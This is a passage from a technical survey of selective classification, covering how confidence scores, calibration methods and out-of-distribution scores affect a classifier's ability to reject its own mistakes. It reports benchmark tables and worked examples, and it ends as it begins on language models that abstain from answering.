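Training with Deep Gamblers' loss sometimes helped even where the method's abstention score did not. Jaeger and colleagues also ranked inputs by the softmax of a network trained with this loss, averaged over dropout runs. Using this softmax instead of the abstention score lowered AURC from 101 to 54.8 on ordinary iWildCam images, from 89.8 to 66.3 on CIFAR-100, and from 11.0 to 7.05 on BREEDS. It was the best method for convolutional networks on three of the six ordinary test sets.

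Ranking inputs by SelectiveNet's softmax confidence instead of its selection output also lowers error rates across coverages and datasets, with no extra computation. The gains from training for abstention therefore come from a better classifier, as Ziyin and colleagues had suggested for Deep Gamblers.

SelectiveNet's loss may explain this. It rewards accepting easy examples up to the target coverage. Once the selection output is near 1 for those examples and near 0 for the rest, the loss does little to rank the accepted examples among themselves, and an operator needs that ranking to set a stricter threshold.

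*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) warns that holding out data to train a separate scorer like ConfidNet can add randomness to both the classifier and the scorer.

### Whether another measure changes the ranking

FD-Shifts uses AURC, which heavily weights confident mistakes. If the most confident 2% of a system's answers were all wrong, they would add about 98 points to its AURC, multiplied by 1,000. A fairly small group of images could therefore account for the 81-point gap between ConfidNet and softmax on iWildCam.

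Traub and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, call the area under their alternative curve AUGRC. Because it divides released mistakes by all inputs, the same 2% would contribute only about 20. For a large test set, AUGRC depends only on AUROC and accuracy, a:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the part of AUGRC that comes from poor ranking, and the second is the part that remains even with a perfect ranking. At 90% accuracy and 90% AUROC, AUGRC is 0.014. One more percentage point of accuracy lowers it by about 0.0018, and one more point of AUROC lowers it by 0.0009. AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same, which isn't true of AURC.

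Traub and colleagues repeated the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores, and the best three changed on five of the six ordinary test sets. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers' abstention score had higher accuracy and a better ranking than entropy with dropout, but dropout still had the better AURC because of a handful of confident mistakes among the 446 Deep Gamblers made. Those images were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so the AURC penalty was partly due to errors in the test set.

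The CIFAR-10 example weakens any conclusion based on small differences in AURC, including some differences between softmax and trained scores. But Traub and colleagues aimed to compare the two measures, not to find the best score, and the change in the top three doesn't mean that trained scores replaced softmax there.

### Rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

Many systems receive both ambiguous inputs and inputs from new classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested scores on both together. In this task, a system should accept correct predictions on familiar inputs and reject everything else. It therefore doesn't need to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier would get wrong.

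Methods designed only to detect unfamiliar inputs can make the combined problem worse. One such method uses the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all logits. In the ape-and-bear example, the score is 4.05 for the gorilla with logits of 4 and 1, and −3.95 for the house number with logits of −4 and −7, so it separates two images that have the same softmax confidence. But an ambiguous animal with two logits of 4 scores 4.69, so the system would accept it before the clear gorilla.

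Xia and Bouganis proposed SIRC, which starts from a softmax score $S_1$ and uses a familiarity score $S_2$ to lower it:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

$S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible softmax score. The researchers set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of familiar inputs, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. For an image with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on the softmax score. For an image five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4, and a softmax confidence of 95% gives the same combined score as a confidence of 60% on an average image.

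They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with nine kinds of unfamiliar images. The residual in the table measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions in which the features of familiar images vary. ViM adds the residual to the energy score. All figures are AUROCs for separating correctly classified familiar images from the inputs named in the column.

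| Score | Wrong answers | All unfamiliar images, average | Similar new classes | Random noise | Colonoscopy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.4% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% | 85.9% | 90.5% | 96.9% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% | 82.0% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 58.5% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 38.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 99.8% | 94.4% |
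| SIRC, entropy and residual | about 90% | 93.4% | 85.9% | 99.0% | 96.7% |

Energy and ViM were about a point better than the maximum softmax probability at detecting unfamiliar images, but eight to ten points worse at detecting wrong answers. SIRC lost less than 0.2 points on wrong answers relative to the softmax score it started from. It performed about as well as entropy on colonoscopy images, where the residual did worse than chance, and gained more than eight points on random noise, where the residual was useful.

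### Deriving the best combined rule

SIRC's formula is a sensible guess. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule that minimises the combined cost. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and let P(x) be the largest class probability for a familiar input at x. Suppose a wrong answer on a familiar input has weight w, an answer on an unfamiliar input has weight u, and rejecting a familiar input has weight r. The weights reflect how bad each outcome is and how common each kind of input is. Rejecting an unfamiliar input costs nothing. The costs at x are then

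$$\text{answer: } w\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\bigl(1 - P(x)\bigr) + u\,p_{\text{out}}(x), \qquad \text{reject: } r\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

As in Chow's proof, the best rule takes the cheaper option for each input. Dividing by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ shows that the system should reject when

$$w\bigl(1 - P(x)\bigr) + u\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > r$$

The first term is the probability of an error, and the second measures how much better the input fits the unfamiliar data than the familiar data. If u is zero, the rule becomes Chow's rule with d = r/w. If w is zero, the rule compares only the densities. It is then the same as the distance rejection of the 1990s when unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly.

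The two-class example from Chow's rule shows why both terms are needed. Suppose unfamiliar readings are spread evenly between −50 and 50, with w = 1, r = 0.2 and u = 0.02.

| Input x | Error term | Density term | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0008 | reject |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0016 | answer |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | about 400 trillion | reject |

Softmax confidence alone accepts x = 10. A familiarity score alone accepts x = 0, where the two classes overlap and familiar inputs are densest, although the classifier can only guess there. Adding the terms also differs from applying a separate threshold to each. An input with an error term of 0.15 and a density term of 0.10 would pass two thresholds of 0.2, but the combined rule rejects it because the terms sum to 0.25.

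Softmax confidence can rank inputs in the wrong order when a class is missing from training. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of showing a meerkat, a 9% chance of showing an ape and a 1% chance of showing a bear. A classifier that knows only apes and bears keeps the 9-to-1 ratio between them, so it is 90% confident in "ape". If another image has a 60% chance of showing an ape and a 40% chance of showing a bear, the classifier is 60% confident in "ape". A confidence threshold rejects the second image first, although "ape" is right 60% of the time for that image and only 9% of the time for the first. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for some sets of class probabilities, no fixed softmax threshold matches the best rejection rule.

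SIRC can't reproduce the best rule either, because it multiplies its two parts where the rule adds them. If the softmax confidence is exactly 1, for instance after rounding, SIRC gives the input the highest possible score no matter how unfamiliar that input is.

### When the density ratio is only a guess

The best rule needs the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, which nobody knows, so Narasimhan and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first puts an existing familiarity score, such as the residual, into the formula and needs no unfamiliar training data. The second trains a network to separate familiar inputs from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, of the kind a deployed system might collect.

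The mixture requires a correction. If a share m of it is familiar, the network learns the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = m + (1-m)\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The last term is zero for inputs that are certainly familiar, so the average ratio over those inputs estimates m. If m is 0.9 and the learned ratio for a new input is 1.9, the corrected ratio is (1.9 − 0.9)/0.1 = 10.

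The researchers tested the methods on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and penalized any answer to an unfamiliar image three times as heavily as a wrong answer to a familiar one. The table gives the area under the risk curve, where lower is better. SIRC and the combined rule both use the residual here. For the last column, nine tenths of the training mixture consisted of unfamiliar images, which came from a different source than the test images.

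| Trained on | Unfamiliar test images | Maximum softmax probability | SIRC | Combined rule, residual | Combined rule, learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.289 |
| CIFAR-100 | scenes | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| CIFAR-100 | textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.461 | 0.249 |
| ImageNet | faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | – |
| ImageNet | textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | – |
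| ImageNet | images chosen to fool a ResNet | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | – |

The combined rule did very well when the residual was informative, but worse than plain softmax when it was not. With another familiarity score, based on the size of the features, it did worse than plain softmax on all eight kinds of unfamiliar images in the ImageNet tests. The familiarity score affected SIRC's performance less than the combined rule's, whether the score was good or bad. An operator who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect might reasonably prefer SIRC, even though its formula isn't optimal.

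The learned ratio was most reliable when the unfamiliar images in the training mixture came from the same source as those in the test. In a separate CIFAR-100 experiment with such a mixture, it gave the best result on five of seven kinds of unfamiliar images, though only a tenth of the mixture was unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues had similarly found that foreign questions helped their scorer more when they resembled the test questions.

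### Acceptance as a likelihood-ratio test

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid separate models of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They describe all inputs by two densities, $p_c$ for those the classifier gets right and $p_w$ for those it gets wrong, whatever the reason. The score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that thresholding this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers rejected. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the probability that the classifier is right. The theory therefore leads to the same ideal ranking as Chow's when all errors are equally bad, but adds another way to estimate it.

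Heng and Soh measure how far an input's features lie from training examples that the classifier got right and from those it got wrong, and use the difference between the two distances as their score. The score is a correctness scorer built from the same distances that familiarity scorers use. They also combine it with the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* had proposed the margin because softmax scores are sensitive to the scale of the logits. The margin requires no training and can't round to 1.

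The image tests mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with changed versions, such as sketches and distorted images. EVA is an ordinary classifier, while CLIP matches images to written class names. The text classifier rated product reviews. The table gives AURC times 1,000, averaged over the image datasets. The last two rows use Mahalanobis distances.

| Score | EVA | CLIP | Shifted product reviews |
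|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.3 | 84.3 | 139 |
| SIRC | 58.7 | 148 | 140 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56.0 | 113 | 222 |
| Logit margin | 41.1 | 56.7 | 141 |
| Difference between distances | 41.8 | 65.0 | 144 |
| Difference and margin combined | 38.6 | 51.2 | 139 |

Learning from wrong answers made distance much more useful. For EVA, ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax, but the difference between distances reduced AURC from 54.3 to 41.8. Gogulapati's later experiment on CIFAR-10 measured distance only from correctly classified images, which may help explain why adding distance made the ranking worse there. SIRC did worse than plain softmax in all three columns, and much worse with CLIP, so its losses are not always as small as in the earlier tests.

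But the untrained margin provided most of the gain. For EVA, it accounts for 13.2 of the 15.7 points by which the combined score beat softmax. The margin ignores every class below the top two. With 1,000 classes, many small probabilities can add up to a large share and lower the softmax confidence even when no other class is close. Suppose one image has a top logit of 8, a second of 4 and 998 others at 0, which gives a softmax confidence of 74%. Another has a top logit of 8, a second of 6 and all others very low, which gives 88%. Softmax ranks the second image higher, although the first has the larger margin. On the shifted product reviews, the margin did slightly worse than softmax, and the best combined score, which used softmax instead of the margin, reduced AURC only from 139 to 136.

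The gain from adding the distances also depends on the amount of labelled data. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with CLIP, the margin alone had an AURC of 48.3. When Heng and Soh combined it with distances to nearby right and wrong examples, the AURC fell to 39.8 with all the labelled training images, but only to 48.1 with 0.1% of them, about one image per class.

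## 2022–2025: Why better calibration often leaves rejection unchanged

If a correction changes a classifier's confidence values but keeps their order, the system still rejects the same inputs at a given coverage. Several standard calibration methods keep the order, while others change it, which can make rejection better or worse. Between 2022 and 2025 researchers reached conflicting conclusions about whether calibration helps abstention, partly because they tested different methods.

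### Corrections that keep the order

Let κ(x) be the confidence score of an input x, and let φ be the correction. Suppose φ is strictly increasing, so that if one input scores higher than another before the correction, it also scores higher afterwards. Then, for any threshold θ,

$$\kappa(x) \ge \theta \iff \varphi(\kappa(x)) \ge \varphi(\theta)$$

Because φ is increasing, it maps scores below θ to values below φ(θ) and all other scores to φ(θ) or above. A system that uses the corrected score with the threshold φ(θ) therefore answers exactly the inputs it answered before. It makes the same mistakes at every coverage, so AURC and AUROC do not change.

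The proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from. If the classifier is more confident about an image of a house number than one of a gorilla, it still is after any strictly increasing correction, so the system can't reject the house number without also rejecting the gorilla.

With two classes, temperature scaling is such a correction, because the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with that gap at any temperature. In an extreme example, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies temperature scaling to a language model's stated confidence in its answers to medical questions, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the two classes. The best temperature was about 48, which turns a stated confidence of 99% into 52% and one of 90% into 51%, but the risk-coverage curve stayed the same.

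Confidence can still be useful for rejection in such cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that moderate online content. When one model, Gemma-2-9B, answered only the half of the items with the highest confidence, its error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. Temperature scaling improved calibration but could not lower that error rate further.

### A threshold with a meaning

Calibration does let us choose a threshold from the costs alone, as in Chow's rule, which answers when confidence is at least 1 − d, where d is the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error. Suppose d is 0.05, so the threshold is 95%, and a two-class network's logits are twice as large as they should be, so T = 2 calibrates it perfectly. Before temperature scaling, the network reaches 95% confidence at a logit gap of 2.9, where it is right only 81% of the time. Afterward, it reaches 95% at a gap of 5.9,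 where it is right 95% of the time.

At a fixed threshold of 95%, the corrected system answers fewer inputs and makes fewer errors. But the operator could get the same result from the uncorrected scores by setting the threshold at 99.7%. Whether calibration appears to help abstention can therefore depend on whether a test fixes the threshold or the coverage.

### Binning creates ties

Histogram binning gives every input in a bin the same confidence, so it isn't strictly increasing. In the example with ten predictions, the upper bin holds six predictions, one of them wrong, and the lower bin holds four, two of them wrong. After binning, a system that answers seven inputs must answer all six in the upper bin and one chosen at random from the lower bin. Its expected error rate is 21%, compared with 14% under the original order.

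Ties from binning can also remove a bad ordering. If the system answers only three of the ten inputs, its expected error rate is 17% after binning, compared with 33% before, because it gets the third input in the original ranking wrong. But a useful confidence score ranks inputs better than chance within most bins, and binning discards that information.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for abstention and cite experiments in which it lowered AUROC. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), had listed a form of binning among the ways to improve the ranking. Isotonic regression also creates ties, because it fits a step function.

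Some scores are tied before any correction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a language model whose stated probabilities took only a few different values. Temperature scaling raised its ECE from 9.3% to 14.4%, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.7%. But a correction that uses only the confidence cannot separate two answers that start with the same confidence.

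### How temperature scaling can change the order

With three or more classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input but doesn't always keep the order of the inputs by confidence. For example, a network that knows apes, bears and cars could be more confident about an animal photographed at dusk than about a badly blurred photograph at one temperature, and less confident at another.

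| Image | Logits for ape, bear, car | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal at dusk | 4, 3, −10 | 0.731 | 0.62 |
| Blurred photograph | 4, 2.3, 2.3 | 0.732 | 0.54 |

At T = 1 the blurred photograph ranks just above the animal. The order switches at T ≈ 1.01, and by T = 2 the blurred photograph ranks well below. As in ODIN, the confidence depends on the gaps between the top logit and the others, which are 1 and 14 for the animal and both 1.7 for the blurred photograph. At a very low temperature, the smallest gap matters most, so the ranking approaches that of the logit margin, which is larger for the blurred photograph. At a very high temperature, the ranking depends on the average gap, which is larger for the animal.

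The temperature that gives the best calibration need not give the best ranking.

### Training methods that harm the ranking

Some methods improve calibration by changing how the network is trained. The order-preservation proof doesn't cover them, because they change the weights and not only the score. Zhu and colleagues tested whether these methods make a network's mistakes easier to detect.

Label smoothing, a common method, trains the network towards less extreme probabilities. With ten classes, the target might be 91% for the true class and 1% for each of the others. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. The table gives results for a ResNet-110. The fourth column shows the share of wrong answers that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of correct ones.

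| Training method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 9.9 | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 10.7 | 45.9% | 84.2% |
| Penalty on large logits | 87.2% | 14.2 | 45.7% | 82.7% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 15.1 | 41.2% | 84.0% |
| Similar outputs within each class | 85.9% | 18.0 | 44.0% | 84.0% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 24.5 | 44.8% | 82.9% |

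Every method lowered AUROC on both datasets, and label smoothing lowered it the most on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing also lowered AUROC by six to eight points in three other network designs. Zhu and colleagues explain that a method can reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on both right and wrong answers until average confidence matches accuracy. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers may then overlap more than before.

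The harm depends on how many answers the operator rejects. At the lenient threshold in the fourth column, label smoothing did as well as ordinary training, and mixup did better. The harm must therefore occur at stricter thresholds, where the system keeps only its most confident answers and some mistakes are among them. An operator who rejects only a few answers might not notice it.

Zhu and colleagues instead recommend training towards weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. They reason that small changes to the weights are less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the correct answer has a wide confidence margin. Their method was better at giving mistakes lower confidence than correct answers than CRL, an earlier method that uses how often the network classified each example correctly during training.

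### Different temperatures for different inputs

The evidence on temperature scaling is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that it did not help detect mistakes. Galil and colleagues (2023) tested it on many ImageNet classifiers and found that it improved selective classification for some and worsened it for others.

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, gave each input its own temperature. Ordinary temperature scaling usually lowers confidence on every input, including those the network classifies correctly. Their method instead works as follows:

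1. Compress the classifier's features into a smaller space and fit one bell-shaped cluster to each class.
2. For a new input, calculate how well it fits each cluster.
3. Feed those values to a small network that outputs a temperature.

They trained both parts on held-out labelled data with the usual classification loss. For a right answer, the loss falls as the temperature approaches zero. For a wrong one, a high temperature usually lowers the loss because it takes probability away from the predicted class. The small network therefore learns to give high temperatures to inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong, which makes it a kind of correctness scorer.

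The table shows how well the networks could reject mistakes, measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate. Higher is better. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | One temperature | A temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 93.96 ± 0.15 | 93.62 ± 0.06 | 94.03 ± 0.18 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 93.07 ± 4.28 | 92.97 ± 4.25 | 93.20 ± 4.25 |
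| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 79.84 ± 2.10 | 79.58 ± 2.06 | 81.26 ± 0.49 |
| WideResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 84.21 ± 1.09 | 84.05 ± 1.09 | 84.68 ± 0.18 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all inputs, made rejection slightly worse in every row, and using a separate temperature for each input made it slightly better. But most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest difference is the decline in rejection performance from ordinary temperature scaling in the first row.

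Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this method can separate inputs even with only two classes. The gorilla and the house number both have a logit gap of 3. If the gorilla gets a temperature of 1 and the house number a temperature of 3, their confidences are 95% and 73%. But as with other trained scorers, training on held-out photographs of apes and bears doesn't teach the method to assign these temperatures. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the method lowered a ResNet-50's ECE to 10.9%, compared with 12.7% for a single temperature and 18.5% for no correction. The rejection results in the table are for undistorted images.

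Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, argue that calibration can help to detect mistakes in some tasks if it corrects underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Their method gives each class its own temperature:

$$T_k = T\,(1 + \gamma\, m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the difference between average confidence and accuracy on class k, rescaled so that the largest difference is 1. When the fitted γ is positive, overconfident classes get a higher temperature and underconfident ones get a lower temperature.

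They tested this with a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, rejecting the inputs with the highest entropy. Ordinary temperature scaling and the class temperatures both beat the uncorrected network, and the class temperatures did better when the system rejected 15% to 40% of inputs. Label smoothing gave the highest accuracy at full coverage but fell behind once the system rejected 5%. In another comparison, an uncorrected Swin Transformer was the most accurate of the ImageNet classifiers at full coverage but lost its lead at a rejection rate of 15%. With class temperatures, it kept the lead up to 30%. The evidence is a few plotted curves, but it is consistent with the theory, since both corrections can reorder inputs when there are many classes.

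### Repairing a poor confidence score

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, a larger study, explains why results for temperature scaling differ so much between networks. Cattelan and Silva compared ways of calculating confidence from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers, without retraining them. They chose the settings on 5,000 labelled images and tested on another 45,000.

One of the classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL, was accurate but very poor at ranking its mistakes below its correct predictions. With maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, its error rate stayed above 5% at every coverage. At low coverage, the error rate rose as the system answered fewer inputs.

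The best repair for this network did not use the softmax at all. With μ as the average of the K logits, the new confidence score is

$$\frac{z_{\max} - \mu}{\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The numerator measures how far the top logit is above the average, and the denominator measures the overall size of the logits. As p grows, the largest logits count for more in the denominator and the many small ones for less. The researchers tried several values of p and kept the one with the lowest AURC on the labelled images. They kept the maximum softmax probability if the new score was no better.

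In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, the first image has a top logit of 8, a next-highest logit of 4 and 998 others at 0. The second image has a top logit of 8, a next-highest logit of 6 and the rest at, say, −3. Softmax ranks the second image higher, but with p = 5 the new score is 0.99 for the first and 0.94 for the second.

The table gives normalised AURC, where 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. VGG16 is an older and less accurate network.

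| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| The same, with T chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same, with T chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit, divided by the p-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the last method cut normalised AURC by about 62%. The system could then answer 55.3% of images with an error rate of 2%, which no threshold had achieved before. For VGG16, no method was noticeably better than plain softmax. The logit margin was worse, though Heng and Soh later got most of their gain from the logit margin on other networks.

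Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved. After tuning, a classifier's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Choosing p required fewer than 500 labelled images, or fewer than one for every two classes.

Temperature scaling must have reversed the confidence order of many pairs of inputs for EfficientNet-V2-XL, since changing T alone cut normalised AURC by more than half. Rabanser and Papernot argue that it seldom changes the order, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But once T passes such a temperature, the pair can stay reversed, as in the example with the animal and the blurred photograph. The number of reversals therefore depends on how many pairs switch between T = 1 and the chosen temperature.

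Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very high softmax probabilities tended to rank their mistakes well, while the networks that tuning improved had more moderate probabilities. Overconfidence therefore wasn't the cause of the poor rankings. They think underconfident networks give too much probability to very unlikely classes, whose influence is reduced by both a low temperature and a large p. They suspect label smoothing and mixup are the cause, which would fit Zhu and colleagues' results, but they hadn't established this.

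The temperature chosen for calibration gave the lowest calibration error but improved ranking only slightly. Dividing the logits by their p-norm before the softmax improved ranking much more, but did little for calibration and sometimes made it worse.

The gains also carried over to changed images of the same classes. A ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images and 58.9% accurate on moderately distorted ones. By abstaining on some of the distorted images, the system could reach 80.8% accuracy on the rest. It could answer 52.3% of them with plain softmax and 58.6% with the p-norm score, even though the researchers had tuned the p-norm score only on ordinary images. These tests cover covariate shift but not new classes.

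### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot measured how far selective classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking. If a classifier's accuracy is a, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to a coverage of a. At a higher coverage c, it gives a/c. The gap is the difference between this and the accuracy the system actually achieves, and its average over all coverages is the excess AURC. They attribute the gap to five sources:

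- noise, because even the best possible classifier gets some inputs wrong;
- approximation, because the model is too limited to match the best classifier;
- ranking, because the system accepts inputs that are less likely to be right than some it rejects;
- statistical error from a finite test set;
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

A test with Gemma 3, a small language model, shows the effect of noise. On multiple-choice exam questions, its excess AURC was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest.

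Only the ranking term depends on the order of the confidence scores. If $\eta_h(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's answer to x is right, the term is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A^*_c] - \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A_c]$$

where $A_c$ contains the inputs the system accepts at coverage c, and $A^*_c$ contains the same share of inputs with the highest $\eta_h$. A strictly increasing correction leaves both sets unchanged, so it can't reduce this term.

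The paper's main theorem is false as printed. It bounds the gap by the sum of the noise, approximation and ranking terms, before any statistical error. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, the approximation term is the average of $|\eta_h(x) - \eta(x)|$ over the accepted inputs, where η(x) is the true probability of class 1. Suppose η(x) is 0.1 everywhere and the classifier always answers 1. It is right 10% of the time, so $\eta_h$ equals η and the approximation term is zero. The ranking term is also zero, since every answer is equally likely to be right. The noise term is 0.1, so the bound is 0.1. But at 10% coverage a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy and the system is 10% accurate, so the gap is 0.9.

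The approximation term could instead measure how much less accurate the classifier is than the best possible one. In the example it would be 0.8, and the bound would hold. But the noise and approximation terms would then always add up to the full error rate among the accepted answers, which the gap can never exceed. The theorem would hold without the ranking term, so it couldn't be used to tell how much of the gap comes from poor ranking. The order-preservation proof doesn't depend on this theorem.

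The experiments support the proof more directly. Rabanser gives the following results for CIFAR-100. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions and adds an abstention class. Each ensemble averages five networks.

| Network | Measure | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
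| | ECE | 14.2% | 0.8% | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 6.6% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's ECE but left its excess AURC nearly unchanged. The ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than the temperature-scaled network but a much lower excess AURC. Averaging the members' outputs can change how the inputs rank by confidence.

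Part of the ensembles' advantage may come from better predictions rather than better ranking. Excess AURC still depends on a classifier's accuracy, and Cattelan and Silva cite evidence that ensembles are mainly better classifiers. Fewer mistakes are useful to an operator either way, as long as the operator has the computing capacity to run them.

### Predicting the classifier's own mistakes

Whether there is room for a better ranking can be tested by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, u the error probability implied by the classifier's confidence, and v the second model's prediction. The second model's advantage is the reduction in average squared error:

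$$\text{Adv} = \mathbb{E}[(\ell - u)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(\ell - v)^2]$$

Gollakota and colleagues (2025) linked this advantage to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. According to Rabanser and Papernot's account of the result, a second model can have a substantial advantage only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group that the second model can recognise, and any such miscalibration gives a second model an advantage.

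Kamath and colleagues' questions are an example. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT's accuracy was about 80% on SQuAD questions and 45% on questions from other datasets. Correcting this confidence to 62.5%, the overall accuracy on an equal mix of the two, makes BERT perfectly calibrated on the mix but leaves it off by 17.5 percentage points on each kind. Its average squared error is then 0.234. A second model that recognises the kind of question can reduce this by about 0.03, to 0.204.

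If even the best possible second model has only a small advantage, the ranking is close to the best available. The ranking term is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{Adv}}{c}}$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the accepted inputs and the ideal ones differ on at most a share 2c of all inputs. Rabanser and Papernot omit the c when they print the bound, which makes it too strong at low coverage. Suppose a classifier is always right on 1% of inputs and right half the time on the rest, but has 50.5% confidence on every input. The printed bound limits the loss to 0.07, but at 1% coverage the best ranking would be 100% accurate and a random choice 50.5% accurate, a loss of 0.495.

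A large advantage doesn't prove that the ranking is poor, contrary to what the paper concludes. If a network is 99% confident on easy images but right on 90% of them, and 95% confident on hard images but right on 60%, a second model can have a large advantage just by predicting the correct error rates. Temperature scaling might remove much of that advantage without changing the order in which the network ranks the images. The advantage is a better guide to ranking once the classifier is calibrated overall.

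Rabanser and Papernot trained such second models on the features of a ResNet-18, using a fifth of the training images, held out from the classifier's training. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew during training for plain softmax and remained large with temperature scaling, which suggests that the problem was more than general overconfidence. The advantage stayed near zero for both self-adaptive training and ensembles on CIFAR-100, but only for ensembles on photographs of cars.

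The advantage and the multicalibration error are both averages over the inputs used to measure them, so a test using only pictures of apes and bears wouldn't reveal that a classifier is overconfident about house numbers.

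## 2022–2026: Language models that decline to answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a softmax over its whole vocabulary at each step. If a question comes with lettered options, the model can act as a classifier, and the usual confidence score is the probability of its top letter. Open questions are harder because they have no fixed list of classes. The same answer can take many forms, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and each form gets only part of the probability.

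Researchers therefore estimate confidence in several ways. They read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, ask the model to state its confidence in words, train an extra output to predict whether the answer will be right, or have a separate model check the answer. The extra output and the separate checker are both correctness scorers.

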